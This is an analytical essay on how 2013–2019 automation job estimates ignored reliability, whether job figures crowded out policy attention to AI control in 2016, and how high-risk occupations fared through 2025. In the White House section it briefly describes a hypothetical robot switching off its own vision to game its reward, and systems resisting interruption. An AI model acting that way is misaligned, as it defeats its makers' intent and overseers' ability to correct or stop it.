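Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly, including in unusual conditions. Frey and Osborne knew that it mattered, but they labelled occupations only as automatable or not, and none of their nine O*NET variables measured how serious a mistake would be. McKinsey accepted a laboratory demonstration as sufficient evidence that a technology could do a task. Some later scores for language models included a minimum standard of quality, but the best-known estimates of 2013 to 2019 seldom accounted for failures.

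The amount of work a machine saves can depend on how easily people can find its errors. Suppose a bank's software reads 10,000 cheques a day and gets 99 per cent of them right, which leaves 100 errors. If the software can pick out the 300 cheques it is least sure of, and these include nearly all the errors, a clerk can check those and the bank needs few other readers. If the errors are scattered at random, someone has to check all 10,000 and the bank saves very little work. An estimate based only on whether a machine can read cheques would be the same in both cases.

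An average can also hide rare and serious mistakes. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House's first general report on AI, noted that the best system's error rate in a well-known image recognition contest fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, against about 5 per cent for people. Yet some image models confidently identified objects in pictures that look like random noise to a person. One photo-captioning system labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla", although its developers' tests had shown high accuracy across all photos.

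Reliability is part of technical feasibility, which the estimates were meant to measure. A defender of the estimates could instead group it with wages and regulation, which affect adoption and which Frey and Osborne openly left out. But low wages make it unprofitable to use a machine that can do the job, whereas a high failure rate means the machine can't do the job, at least to the standard people now expect.

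Replacing a worker also moves responsibility to somebody else. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that a driverless car might cause one kind of harm to avoid another. The manufacturer, the software developers or the owner might then be liable. In July 2016 the British government proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover drivers who had handed full control to the vehicle, and leaving the courts to decide who was at fault. An employer thinking of replacing a driver would want to know who would be liable, but this has no effect on an exposure score.

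### The driving jobs

The White House's estimate for driving jobs left out reliability. In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President published a calculation by the Council of Economic Advisers that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs. The Council picked occupations that involve a lot of driving and little leading or coordinating of other people. It then multiplied the number of jobs in each occupation by a replacement weight, the share of those jobs under threat.

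| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Replacement weight | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 0.8–1.0 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 0.2–0.6 | 165,300–495,910 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 0.3–0.4 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed ride-service drivers | 364,000 | 0.9–1.0 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.6–1.0 | 108,580–180,960 |
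| City and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 0.6–1.0 | 101,170–168,620 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | | 2,196,940–3,089,990 |

The weights depend on what drivers do besides driving. School-bus drivers look after children, so the Council expected most of those jobs to survive in a changed form. Intercity bus drivers have fewer other duties, and the Council judged that heavy truck drivers have fewer still, so the weights for both go up to 1.0. Heavy truck drivers account for more than half of both the low and the high total.

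This sensibly allows for the non-driving part of a job and is more careful than a single score for each occupation. But the calculation assumes that the vehicle can do the driving. A weight of 1.0 makes sense only if the vehicle can complete every trip without a person.

Two months earlier, the National Science and Technology Council had explained why that would be difficult. People in the United States drive about 100 million miles for every road death, and officials called matching that record "a formidable challenge". Nobody can describe driving concisely. For example, a skilled driver may cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash, though the traffic rules forbid it. Each such situation is rare, but a self-driving vehicle has to handle a great many of them to fail as seldom as a person does.

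Machine learning makes rare cases even harder, because a system is most dependable on cases that resemble its training examples. Commercial airlines share incident data across the industry, but American car makers had no comparable system. Officials noted that without data on near misses, vehicles had to be driven more miles to establish that they were safe.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much mileage that could be. If deaths happen at random at a rate of one per 100 million miles, the chance of driving m million miles without any is

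P = e^(−m/100)

To be 95 per cent confident that its vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers, a company needs them to drive about 300 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take six years, or longer if there were a death.

The number of jobs lost then depends on what happens when the vehicle gets into difficulty. A truck that drives 100,000 miles a year and meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles would need help ten times a year. If the law or the owner requires a person in the cab for those ten occasions, no driving jobs disappear, although the machine does nearly all the driving. If one person in a control room can deal with them remotely while looking after 20 trucks, 19 of every 20 driving jobs could go. The share of jobs lost with the same vehicle could therefore be anywhere from nothing to 95 per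 cent, whereas the Council's weights for heavy trucks start at 80 per cent.

The Council did caution that its total left out any new jobs and that the changes might take "years or decades" because employers adopt new technology slowly. It gave no date, so nobody can say the forecast failed. Ten years later, driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still drive nearly all of the country's trucks, vans and buses.

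Reliability must explain some of that gap, but any percentage would be a guess. Automated vehicles are expensive, firms replace their fleets gradually, and laws differ between states. Several of these obstacles also partly reflect the risk of failure, which can lead regulators to withhold permits, insurers to charge high premiums and companies to pay people to watch their vehicles. Treating these obstacles as separate causes would understate the effect of reliability.

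A similar problem came up at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in May 2016. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, told MPs that driverless trials in California had shown lower accident rates than ordinary driving. Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, wanted firmer evidence than a machine being better than a bad driver. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, suggested that the real test would come when driverless cars were cheaper to insure. Insurers have to price failures, so premiums would have given the Council a better guide to reliability than the tasks in a bus driver's job description.

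### What would count as crowding out?

Crowding out happens when one issue takes attention or resources that another would otherwise have had. Here the neglected issue would be control, people's ability to keep an AI system doing what they intend and to correct or stop it. To show that the job figures caused the neglect, a critic would need evidence that:

- officials had too little time, money or space to deal with both subjects
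- people were asking them to act on control, and they passed those people over
- no other explanation fits the record better.

Officials rarely record why they left something out, so any answer to this question has to be inferred from what governments published, whom they heard from and how much action they called for. The two best-documented cases are the White House and the House of Commons, which both published their AI reports on 12 October 2016.

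### The White House's two reports

The argument that the White House gave too little attention to safety and control starts with how it divided the subject. The National Science and Technology Council's October report had one page on jobs and the economy and recommended a second report on them. That report, published in December, had 45 pages, including 17 on policy responses, mostly training, benefits and pay. Safety and control took up less than three pages of the October report, and the White House did not produce a separate report on them.

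The recommendations also differ in firmness. Of the 23 in the October report, only the one on jobs set a deadline, the end of the year, which the White House met with eleven days to spare. Four recommendations came from the chapter on fairness, safety and governance. Two concerned automated decisions about individuals, and were that federal agencies take "extra care" over their own systems and review the terms of grants to states. The third was that schools and universities teach ethics and safety. The fourth, which required no government action, was that AI and safety professionals keep working towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

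In one much stronger sentence, officials wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners lack justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. But the sentence wasn't a recommendation, and they didn't name anyone to enforce it.

In the passage people quote most often, officials wrote that the distant prospect of general AI outgrowing human intelligence "should have little impact on current policy". General AI is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of intellectual tasks. Read alongside the separate report on jobs, the quoted sentence makes it look as though the White House had put the economy ahead of keeping AI under control.

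The rest of the record makes this much less convincing. The White House held a workshop on safety and control in June 2016, one of five on AI that year. Several speakers discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, and its first author, Dario Amodei, spoke too. The October report quoted the paper's list of problems in full. The paper uses an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate them:

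- The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- If its makers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision.
- It can't ask people about every object, so it has to learn to keep a stray phone and throw away a sweet wrapper.
- It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office.

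Most of these are problems of reliability. The robot that blinds itself is a problem of control, because it does what its makers rewarded and not what they wanted. The White House was probably not trying to avoid the subject, since it gave most of a page to it.

People who worried about control could also submit written comments to the White House, which asked for them in June and received 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI systems under control, collected some of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI researcher Andrew Critch argued that engineers should look for ways their systems could fail, as computer security teams do when they try to break into their own networks. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to stop a system from resisting when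 people try to interrupt it. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on systems that learn what their users value.

Others wanted officials to worry less. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI were based on a misunderstanding of the technology. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios kept out of serious policy discussions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, took a middle position. It reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and funding for it.

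The White House's recommendation on safety engineering closely follows the AAAI's idea but leaves out the funding. A research plan published alongside the October report partly filled that gap by making the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies. MIRI called the October report "very promising", which suggests it did not feel the government had ignored its concerns.

Officials gave two reasons for the "little impact" sentence, and neither concerned jobs. They agreed with what they called the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. They also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not fears about general AI were justified, by dealing with current risks to safety, privacy and security and investing in research on longer-term ones.

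That second argument is only partly right. Work on the cleaning robot's problems would help with both present and future systems. But Critch wanted researchers to develop a theory for reasoning about a superintelligent machine before anyone ran one, because even a test would be too dangerous. A government that took the fear seriously would pay for much more of that work than one that didn't. The sentence was a judgement about priorities, and critics can fault officials for it without citing the 47 per cent figure.

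The separate jobs report is also weaker evidence of officials' priorities than it looks. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at Edinburgh, praised officials for having "wisely" ignored the idea of machines overtaking people, but complained that they had "hived off" the question of how to spread AI's economic benefits. He expected AI to destroy many more jobs than it created, at least at first, and thought there might be a period of mass unemployment. He saw the follow-on report as a way of putting off a difficult subject. He had the same complaint about autonomous weapons, so postponing a topic does not show that officials thought it more important.

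It is also unclear whether job estimates and work on reliability and control competed for the same people. John Holdren and Megan Smith, the president's chief science and technology advisers, signed the letters introducing both reports, so both subjects took up some of their attention. But the Council of Economic Advisers produced the job estimates, and without the Oxford figures its economists would probably have studied wages or trade rather than reliability and control.

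### The Commons inquiry

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee listed jobs first in its terms of reference but heard witnesses in roughly the opposite order. Experts on testing, weapons and long-term risk appeared on 24 May 2016, five weeks before Osborne and Knowles-Cutler did.

The transcript of the May session shows MPs repeatedly returning to control. Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the committee, began with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Dowd asked how anyone could be sure that a system which keeps learning had learned what its makers intended. Nick Jennings, speaking for a Royal Society working group, said engineers could prove that fixed software would or would not do certain things, if they were willing to pay for the best tools, but scientists did not know how to do this in general for systems that adapt.

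Graham Stringer, who later asked the jobs witnesses about productivity, raised the same problem with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, asking how people could control a system if they didn't know how it reached its conclusions. Cotton-Barratt called this "a real obstacle". Blackwood asked whether it was too early for research on checking such systems or whether too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt replied that it was "mostly that not enough people are doing it". He said that a technology is normally easier to study once someone has built it, but that this one might change society so much that people should start early.

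He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it was too early for definite answers to many of the long-term questions, and that legislators should not try to supply them. He did not ask for new laws, only that rules for current systems should still work if those systems became far more capable. The lack of a law on general AI in 2016 is therefore poor evidence that MPs ignored the people who worried about it.

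His institute and three others, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had suggested in writing a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on IVF in the 1980s. The think tank Nesta also wanted a commission on machine intelligence. The committee's main proposal on ethics was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would set out principles and advise on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. On this point the committee, at least, gave the people most concerned about control roughly what they asked for.

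MPs gave these issues plenty of room in the finished report. The chapter on ethical and legal issues has 37 paragraphs, and the one on the economy and jobs has 26. Only four paragraphs cover safety in the narrow sense of checking that systems work as intended. MPs mentioned two recent projects there, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch" that a system would not learn to avoid.

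The table compares the recommendations in the two October reports.

| Report | Jobs and skills | Safety, ethics and control |
|---|---|---|
| White House | 1 of 23: a second report by the end of the year | 4 of 23 from the chapter on fairness and safety, with no deadlines |
| Commons committee | 2 of 8: the government "must" publish its Digital Strategy "without delay" | 4 of 8: a standing commission, but no sector-wide regulation yet |

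In both countries, the advice on jobs and skills was more urgent, though there was more advice on safety and ethics. This difference may have had little to do with alarm about jobs. The British Digital Strategy was months overdue, and the American jobs report only had to be written. In 2016 there was no method for verifying learning systems, so nobody could have asked a minister to publish one "without delay".

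Michael Osborne, one of the two people behind the 47 per cent figure, connects the two subjects better than any other witness. MPs quoted him on jobs in one chapter and on verification in the next. He told them that AI researchers had concentrated on slightly improving results on well-defined problems and had treated understanding their algorithms as a secondary goal. As a result, he said, "we are not where we would want to be" in verifying them, though there was now some progress. The committee did not ask what the gaps in verification meant for his estimate that 35 per cent of British jobs were at high risk of automation.

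The White House left the same gap. Its October report gave the death rate that automated vehicles would need to match, and its December report gave the number of driving jobs they might replace, but the Council's weights did not connect the two. The evidence that governments treated reliability and jobs as separate subjects is much stronger than the evidence that they forgot about reliability.

### Rival explanations

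Expert forecasts of when general AI might arrive explain much about the attention given to reliability and control. Jennings told MPs that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Cotton-Barratt said that experts in several surveys typically gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. The National Science and Technology Council gave a range from 2030 to "centuries from now", and recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, though it took forty.

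An official who heard all this could reasonably have made general AI a low priority without seeing a single job estimate. Giving it almost no weight was less reasonable, because a 10 per cent chance within 14 years of something that Stephen Hawking and others thought might be the best or worst event in human history would normally call for some preparation. Forecasters now expect it much sooner. But if this was a mistake, it came from the experts' dates and from how officials treated small probabilities.

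Another possible explanation is that AI experts disagreed about what to worry about. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Futurists want attention for AI that could transform the world, even if it is far off. Some want to build general intelligence, and others reason that future lives matter as much as present ones and could be far more numerous. Presentists want attention for existing and upcoming systems. Many AI researchers also feared for their field's reputation, which had suffered before when bold predictions failed.

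The argument became heated in 2016. In the *New York Times*, the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford called talk of an existential threat "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, had compared such worries to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. At White House events that year, according to an account that Baum cites, many speakers urged a focus on short-term concerns rather than general AI.

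A general preference among officials for near-term issues fits the documents better than the idea that job figures crowded out other issues. Baum lists disruption to labour markets among the presentists' concerns, alongside discrimination, military uses and the safety of self-driving cars. Officials with that preference would have given space to jobs, bias and vehicle safety and little to superintelligence, as the White House did. The preference would then explain both the attention to jobs and the neglect of long-term control, without one having caused the other.

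Bias and privacy competed with the job figures for the same pages and the same officials' time, yet both still received attention. This suggests that the figures did not use up the attention available for AI's other risks. The White House described criminal sentencing tools that appeared to be racially biased. It also explained how software that looks for false names could wrongly flag members of a small ethnic group because their first names are rare in the data. MPs discussed bias at length and also discussed DeepMind's access to patients' records in the National Health Service.

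The check is not conclusive, because it covers only two reports, both from October 2016. Bias and privacy had recent scandals and identifiable victims, which may have kept them in the reports when space was short. Concern about general AI had neither, so discussion of jobs could have displaced it even though bias was still covered. Settling the question would require counting topics across many national AI strategies and comparing governments that relied heavily on job estimates with governments that did not.

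In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that same month, Baum (2016) blamed governments' limited capacity. Computer science had less of a tradition of engaging with policy than biotechnology or nuclear engineering, many people in technology distrusted regulation, and private firms paid too well for experts to want government jobs. On this view, governments had few people who could have written a policy on control even if ministers had asked for one. Baum proposed research that would serve both camps, such as work on avoiding harmful side effects. This might stop a military drone from killing civilians now and a future superintelligence from doing damage in pursuit of some other goal.

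Officials may also have written fewer new recommendations about failures because they expected existing regulators to deal with them. Most people who commented to the White House thought that broad regulation of AI would be unwise and that agencies should adapt the rules they had. The Department of Transportation already regulated cars and aircraft and could recall unsafe vehicles. The White House asked it to develop its rules for automated vehicles and to work with industry on sharing safety data. Relying on existing regulators was reasonable for cars, but it did not help with software that no agency was responsible for, such as a program that drafts contracts.

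The job figures may still have had a smaller effect. The White House had a team of economists, a public list of 702 scores and official wage data, so it could chart the possible effects on jobs within weeks. There was no comparable figure for control. Ministers and journalists find it easier to discuss a problem with a percentage attached, which may have helped to make jobs the standard example of what AI would do to society. This is plausible, but neither government's documents can show how much difference it made.

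### Can people worry about both?

The crowding-out claim depends on concern about one AI risk reducing concern about another. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar idea in a 2025 study, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

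That result counts against the simplest version of the claim, but it does not settle what happened in 2016. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether a job estimate reduces concern about control. They also measured worry among members of the public, who can easily worry about one more thing, whereas a committee with twelve witnesses and a fixed number of meetings has to choose which topics to cover.

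Events since 2023 are a closer test of whether governments can act on control amid alarm about jobs. New estimates of the jobs exposed to language models brought back the headlines of 2013 in the same years that governments held summits and passed laws on AI safety. Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up an institute to test advanced models. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have human oversight and appropriate accuracy. Alarm about jobs did not stop governments from acting on control, and the public success of chatbots probably increased both the alarm and the action.

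This shows that crowding out is not inevitable, but it may still have happened in 2016, when far fewer officials worked on AI and each extra report took up more of their time. Britain now has one body that tests advanced AI models and another, the AI and the Future of Work Unit, that studies their effect on employment. Each subject has its own staff, but the old division between them remains. To estimate how many drivers or clerks a system will replace, the employment unit would need failure rates from the testing body.

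## Did the jobs rated at high risk disappear?

Coelli and Borland found that the high-risk occupations, as a group, had about 7 per cent more American jobs in 2018 than in 2013. This does not refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated only what machines could do. Their time frame of "perhaps a decade or two" also extends to 2033 if counted from 2013.

### What would count as a test?

The most direct test would be to check whether machines can now do every task in each of the 37 occupations that the Oxford group labelled automatable. Employment data are much easier to get, but they test the estimate only indirectly. If cashiers keep their jobs, the machines may be incapable of the work, too expensive or unpopular with shoppers, and only the first would be evidence against the score. If cashiers lose their jobs because people shop online, the score may look correct even if machines can't do a cashier's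 work.

As a fair compromise, Coelli and Borland tested whether occupations with high scores had done worse than those with low scores, rather than whether 47 per cent of jobs had gone. A ranking that fails this test is of little use to a labour ministry, whatever caveats its makers attached.

The estimated percentage of workers at risk is harder to test than the ranking of jobs by risk, because it depends heavily on the choice of model. In *Revisiting the Past, Present, and Future of Work*, Stephany (2023) reported that he and his colleagues had replicated several well-known studies with the same expert opinions and found anywhere from 9 to 54 per cent of workers at risk. Almost any loss of jobs would therefore match some version of the estimate, and a defender could blame slow adoption for a smaller loss.

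The popular reading, that about half of all jobs would vanish within 20 years, has so far been badly wrong. To lose half its jobs in two decades, an occupation has to shrink by roughly a quarter each decade. Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2022 that only 15 per cent of American occupations, with 9 per cent of the jobs, had shrunk that fast between 1999 and 2018. Total employment rose by 17 per cent over the same period. Handel treated the 47 per cent estimate as a forecast of job losses, so his comparison is stronger evidence against the headlines than against the paper.

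### Riskier and safer occupations since 2012

Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez tested the OECD's estimates, which were based on the 70 Oxford labels and had put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk. Their study, summarised in the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), covered 38 occupational groups in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6 per cent in the riskier half of the groups and 18 per cent in the safer half. Six groups shrank, including clerical support workers and metalworkers. Five were in the riskier half, and the sixth, sales workers, was just outside it.

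The ranking was therefore informative on average, but it was wrong about the group it rated most at risk. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk, with half of their jobs above the threshold, yet their employment grew faster than that of every other group except information technology professionals. The averages also weight small and large occupations equally.

Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth. Slovakia, which had the highest estimated risk, added jobs faster than average, and Norway, which had the lowest, added them more slowly. The OECD suggested that automation raises productivity and lowers prices, so people buy more and firms hire more. The recovery from the financial crisis also lifted employment, though the countries the crisis hit hardest were not the ones with the most jobs at risk.

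Workers in occupations at high risk of automation did lose some job security. For every extra 10 percentage points of risk, the time people had spent with their employer, adjusted for age, fell by about a month over the seven years. In 2012, 74 per cent of workers with little schooling were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 per cent of the highly educated. The employment rate of people with little schooling still kept pace with everyone else's, largely because there were fewer of them each year.

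In the United States, the gap was smaller. Coelli and Borland compared 701 occupations and found that those above Frey and Osborne's 0.7 threshold grew by 7.4 per cent between 2013 and 2018, against 10.9 per cent for the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance. The full set of scores predicted growth better than the threshold did, but on its own explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations.

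The categories that Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed in 2003 explained about 8 per cent. Routine office and sales work grew by about 1 per cent in five years, while every other broad category grew by 11 or 12 per cent. That is why the scores added nothing significant to the older categories. The OECD's 12-point gap may partly reflect the same long decline in routine work.

Frey and Osborne's theory that dexterity protects a job matched employment growth better than their scores, which pointed the other way, but the support is only partial. Occupations that needed the least dexterity and awkward movement grew about 6 percentage points more slowly than those in the middle third, as the theory implied. Those that needed the most did no better than the middle third.

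### The examples that writers chose

Books and articles on automation usually illustrated the danger with particular occupations. Handel collected 27 of these occupations from widely cited works and found that employment in them grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6 per cent for all American jobs.

Handel separated ten occupations that mainly faced new AI and robots from 17 that earlier computing had already affected. Employment grew by 13.9 per cent in the first group and 2.7 per cent in the second. If the new technology had been causing unusual job losses, they should have appeared in the first group.

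Several of the ten jobs had seemed obvious candidates for automation. In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that it said could make 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers expected this and rival machines to cut fast food employment by a quarter to a half by about 2030. But fast food and counter jobs grew by 30 per cent in the decade to 2018. Jobs for interpreters and translators grew by 49 per cent while machine translation improved. The number of maids and housekeepers barely changed after 16 years of robot vacuum cleaners, although vacuuming takes up a meaningful share of their time.

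Some high-risk occupations did shrink sharply, but not always because of automation. Telemarketing jobs fell by 51 per cent between 2008 and 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed most of the fall to "do not call" registers and caller ID. An analyst who compared only the risk score and the job losses would have counted telemarketing as a correct prediction by the Oxford model.

Handel's list is a better test of the wider literature than of the Oxford scores, because it includes surgeons and lawyers, whom Frey and Osborne had labelled safe. It also ends too early to test some predictions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that the outlook for radiologists over the next five to ten years was quite negative. The number of American radiologists treating patients rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019, but only three of those years came after his remark.

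A second list in the same review, of the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018, fits Frey and Osborne's labels better. Eight of the 30 are among the 37 occupations they labelled automatable, including data entry keyers (down 66 per cent), switchboard operators (71 per cent) and file clerks (59 per cent). None is among the 33 they labelled safe. But 14 of the 19 years had passed by the time they published, so they may have recognised jobs that were already in decline.

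### Five occupations, 2009 to 2025

The table follows five occupations from 2009, just before the year that Frey and Osborne used for their job counts, to 2025. The 2009 figures come from Handel's review. The 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with the count of cashiers taken from *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* and the rest from *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). All the figures come from the same survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed.

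| Occupation | 2013 score | Jobs in 2009 | Jobs in May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 0.98 | 298,200 | 274,330 | −8% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 3,439,400 | 3.1 million | −10% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 0.94 | 246,800 | 392,880 | +59% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 367,900 | 92,230 | −75% |
| Software developers | 0.04 (applications), 0.13 (systems) | 880,700 | 1,687,890 | +92% |
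| All occupations | | 130.6 million | 155.5 million | +19% |

The decline in cashiers is the strongest evidence for the scores. Their number fell, partly because of technology, while total employment rose by a fifth. But the technology was self-checkout and mobile payment, neither of which relies heavily on AI, and self-checkout leaves much of the work to the customer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a further fall of 6 per cent by 2035. That would leave about 2.9 million cashiers more than 20 years after the model put the probability of automation at 0.97.

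Paralegal work shows that a machine can take over a task without shrinking the occupation. Frey and Osborne had pointed to software that sorts legal documents, and such software did spread. But the legal scholar Dana Remus and the economist Frank Levy found that lawyers spent only about 4 per cent of their billed hours reviewing documents. The Bureau also expected firms to give paralegals more of the work that legal secretaries and junior lawyers used to do.

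Employment fell most steeply among programmers, whose estimated risk was in the middle of the range. Programmers write code to others' specifications, work that firms can send abroad, and the Bureau attributed most of the projected decline to offshoring. Some of the work probably also moved to people with the title of software developer, since the two jobs share many tasks. Combined employment in the two occupations grew by 43 per cent, so the trend depends on whether the two are counted together.

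The model rated software developers among the safer occupations, and their number nearly doubled, so the score was right on the evidence to 2025. It may not hold in future, because AI systems have become able to do much of the coding that the job involves. The official count would be slow to show any resulting job losses, because each estimate combines three years of survey responses. The May 2025 estimate includes some from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

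Personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people at home, would have been a worse example for the model than any of the five. Frey and Osborne rated them at high risk, but Coelli and Borland found that their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

### Counting the people who lost their jobs

An occupation can grow while many of the people in it lose their jobs. If a bank dismisses ten tellers and hires twelve people who are better at selling, employment rises by two and ten people are out of work. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore looked at unemployment directly. They obtained monthly records from each US state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020, which gave the last occupation of everyone receiving benefits, and calculated

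unemployment risk = U / (U + E)

where U is the number of benefit recipients from an occupation in a given state and month, and E is the number of people employed in it there. If 2,000 former sales workers in a state are on benefits and 98,000 people still work in sales, the risk is 2 per cent. The measure misses anyone who loses a job without claiming, or finds another quickly.

Employment was a poor guide to unemployment risk. In Nebraska, for example, computer and mathematical workers' share of jobs rose along with their unemployment risk.

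Frank and colleagues then tested whether a decade of exposure scores could predict the risk. Frey and Osborne's score explained 0.1 per cent of the variation across occupations, states and months. The score that Arntz and her colleagues had built partly in response explained 10.7 per cent, the most of any single score. Although all the scores were meant to capture something similar, one score explained, on average, only about 11 per cent of the variation in another.

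The scores together explained 29.8 per cent in a single model. The researchers used LASSO regression, which gives each score a weight and drops those that add little. A baseline model using occupations' skills and education, the state, the year and the month explained 57.4 per cent, and adding the scores raised that to 75.5 per cent. The researchers took this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment and that each score captures a different part of it.

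The second conclusion is safer than the first. The unemployment records use only about two dozen broad occupational groups, so a dozen scores together nearly identify each group. The combined model may therefore be learning that, say, construction workers claim benefits more often than teachers, whatever the reason. Frank and colleagues controlled for skills, which removes some of this problem, and they state that they did not establish cause.

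In the model with all the controls, a higher 2013 Oxford score was associated with a lower risk of unemployment. Individual weights are hard to interpret in a model with many overlapping variables, but a government could not have used the scores to decide where to send help for the unemployed.

The Oxford scores were better at predicting how jobs would change than whether they would disappear. Across about 700 occupations, the skills O*NET listed changed more for those with higher scores. This fits the view that automation changes jobs more often than it eliminates them.

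### Frey and Osborne look again

Frey and Osborne revisited their estimate about ten years later in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They now accepted that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, had weakened two of their three bottlenecks, because software could do some creative work and converse well enough to take over some social tasks that happen only online. They expected handling objects in untidy surroundings, and work that depends on meeting people in person and earning their trust, to remain much harder to automate.

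The 2013 model had in practice sorted occupations mostly by creativity and social skill, so a technology that weakens those two barriers to automation undermines the ranking itself. A copywriter and a hairdresser could both score as safe in 2013 for reasons that now apply only to the hairdresser. The revision also moves the risk towards better-paid office work, whereas the White House had used the original scores to argue that low-paid workers were the most exposed.

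### Young workers since 2022

Evidence from 2026 on generative AI and jobs is mixed, and the clearest signs of an effect are among early-career workers. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They also found no widespread displacement, and the title of their paper begins with the words "No Widespread Displacement".

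The Banque de France reported in October that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It found no discernible fall in total employment. Both can be true if, for example, fewer people are leaving their jobs. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. That points to a generally weak market for young workers. An American or French study that looked only at exposed jobs could mistake a similar slump for an effect of AI.

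These studies don't confirm the 47 per cent estimate, because they measure exposure to generative AI, while the Oxford labels concerned the computer-controlled equipment of 2013. If junior software developers are losing out, they are in an occupation that Frey and Osborne rated as one of the safer ones. Their score also gives everyone in an occupation the same risk, so it cannot explain why a 23-year-old would fare worse than a 45-year-old colleague.

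The 2026 studies don't refute the figure either. A fall in hiring may be an early stage of displacement, and employers may adopt technology over the next few years that they could already have bought. Economists could learn more by repeating Coelli and Borland's comparison for the years since 2022, with the 2013 Oxford scores, the older routine categories and a measure of exposure to generative AI in the same model. The Oxford scores would add information only if they explained some of the change that the other two measures don't.

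## Do exposure scores for language models avoid the earlier faults?

Like many others, the Stanford team studying young workers and generative AI identified exposed occupations using scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated the tasks in O*NET by whether a language model could speed them up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. In the title, "GPTs" stands for both "generative pre-trained transformers", the type of model behind ChatGPT, and "general-purpose technologies", the economists' term for inventions like the steam engine.

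Unlike Frey and Osborne, they rated tasks instead of whole occupations. They also had ratings for all the tasks, so they did not need a statistical model to extend 70 hand labels to the rest of the economy.

### Half the time at the same quality

The 2023 version of O*NET listed 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task the question was whether a worker of average expertise, with access to OpenAI's best model, could finish in half the time or less without losing quality. There were four possible answers:

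- E0, no exposure: the model would not halve the time, or the result would be worse. Work that needs a lot of contact in person goes here.
- E1, direct exposure: a chat window is enough, as it might be for translating a letter.
- E2, exposure through software: the model alone is not enough, but it is easy to imagine a program built on it that would be, such as one that searches a law firm's past cases and drafts memos.
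- E3, exposure through images: the worker would also need a system that can read and create pictures. Eloundou and colleagues counted these tasks with E2.

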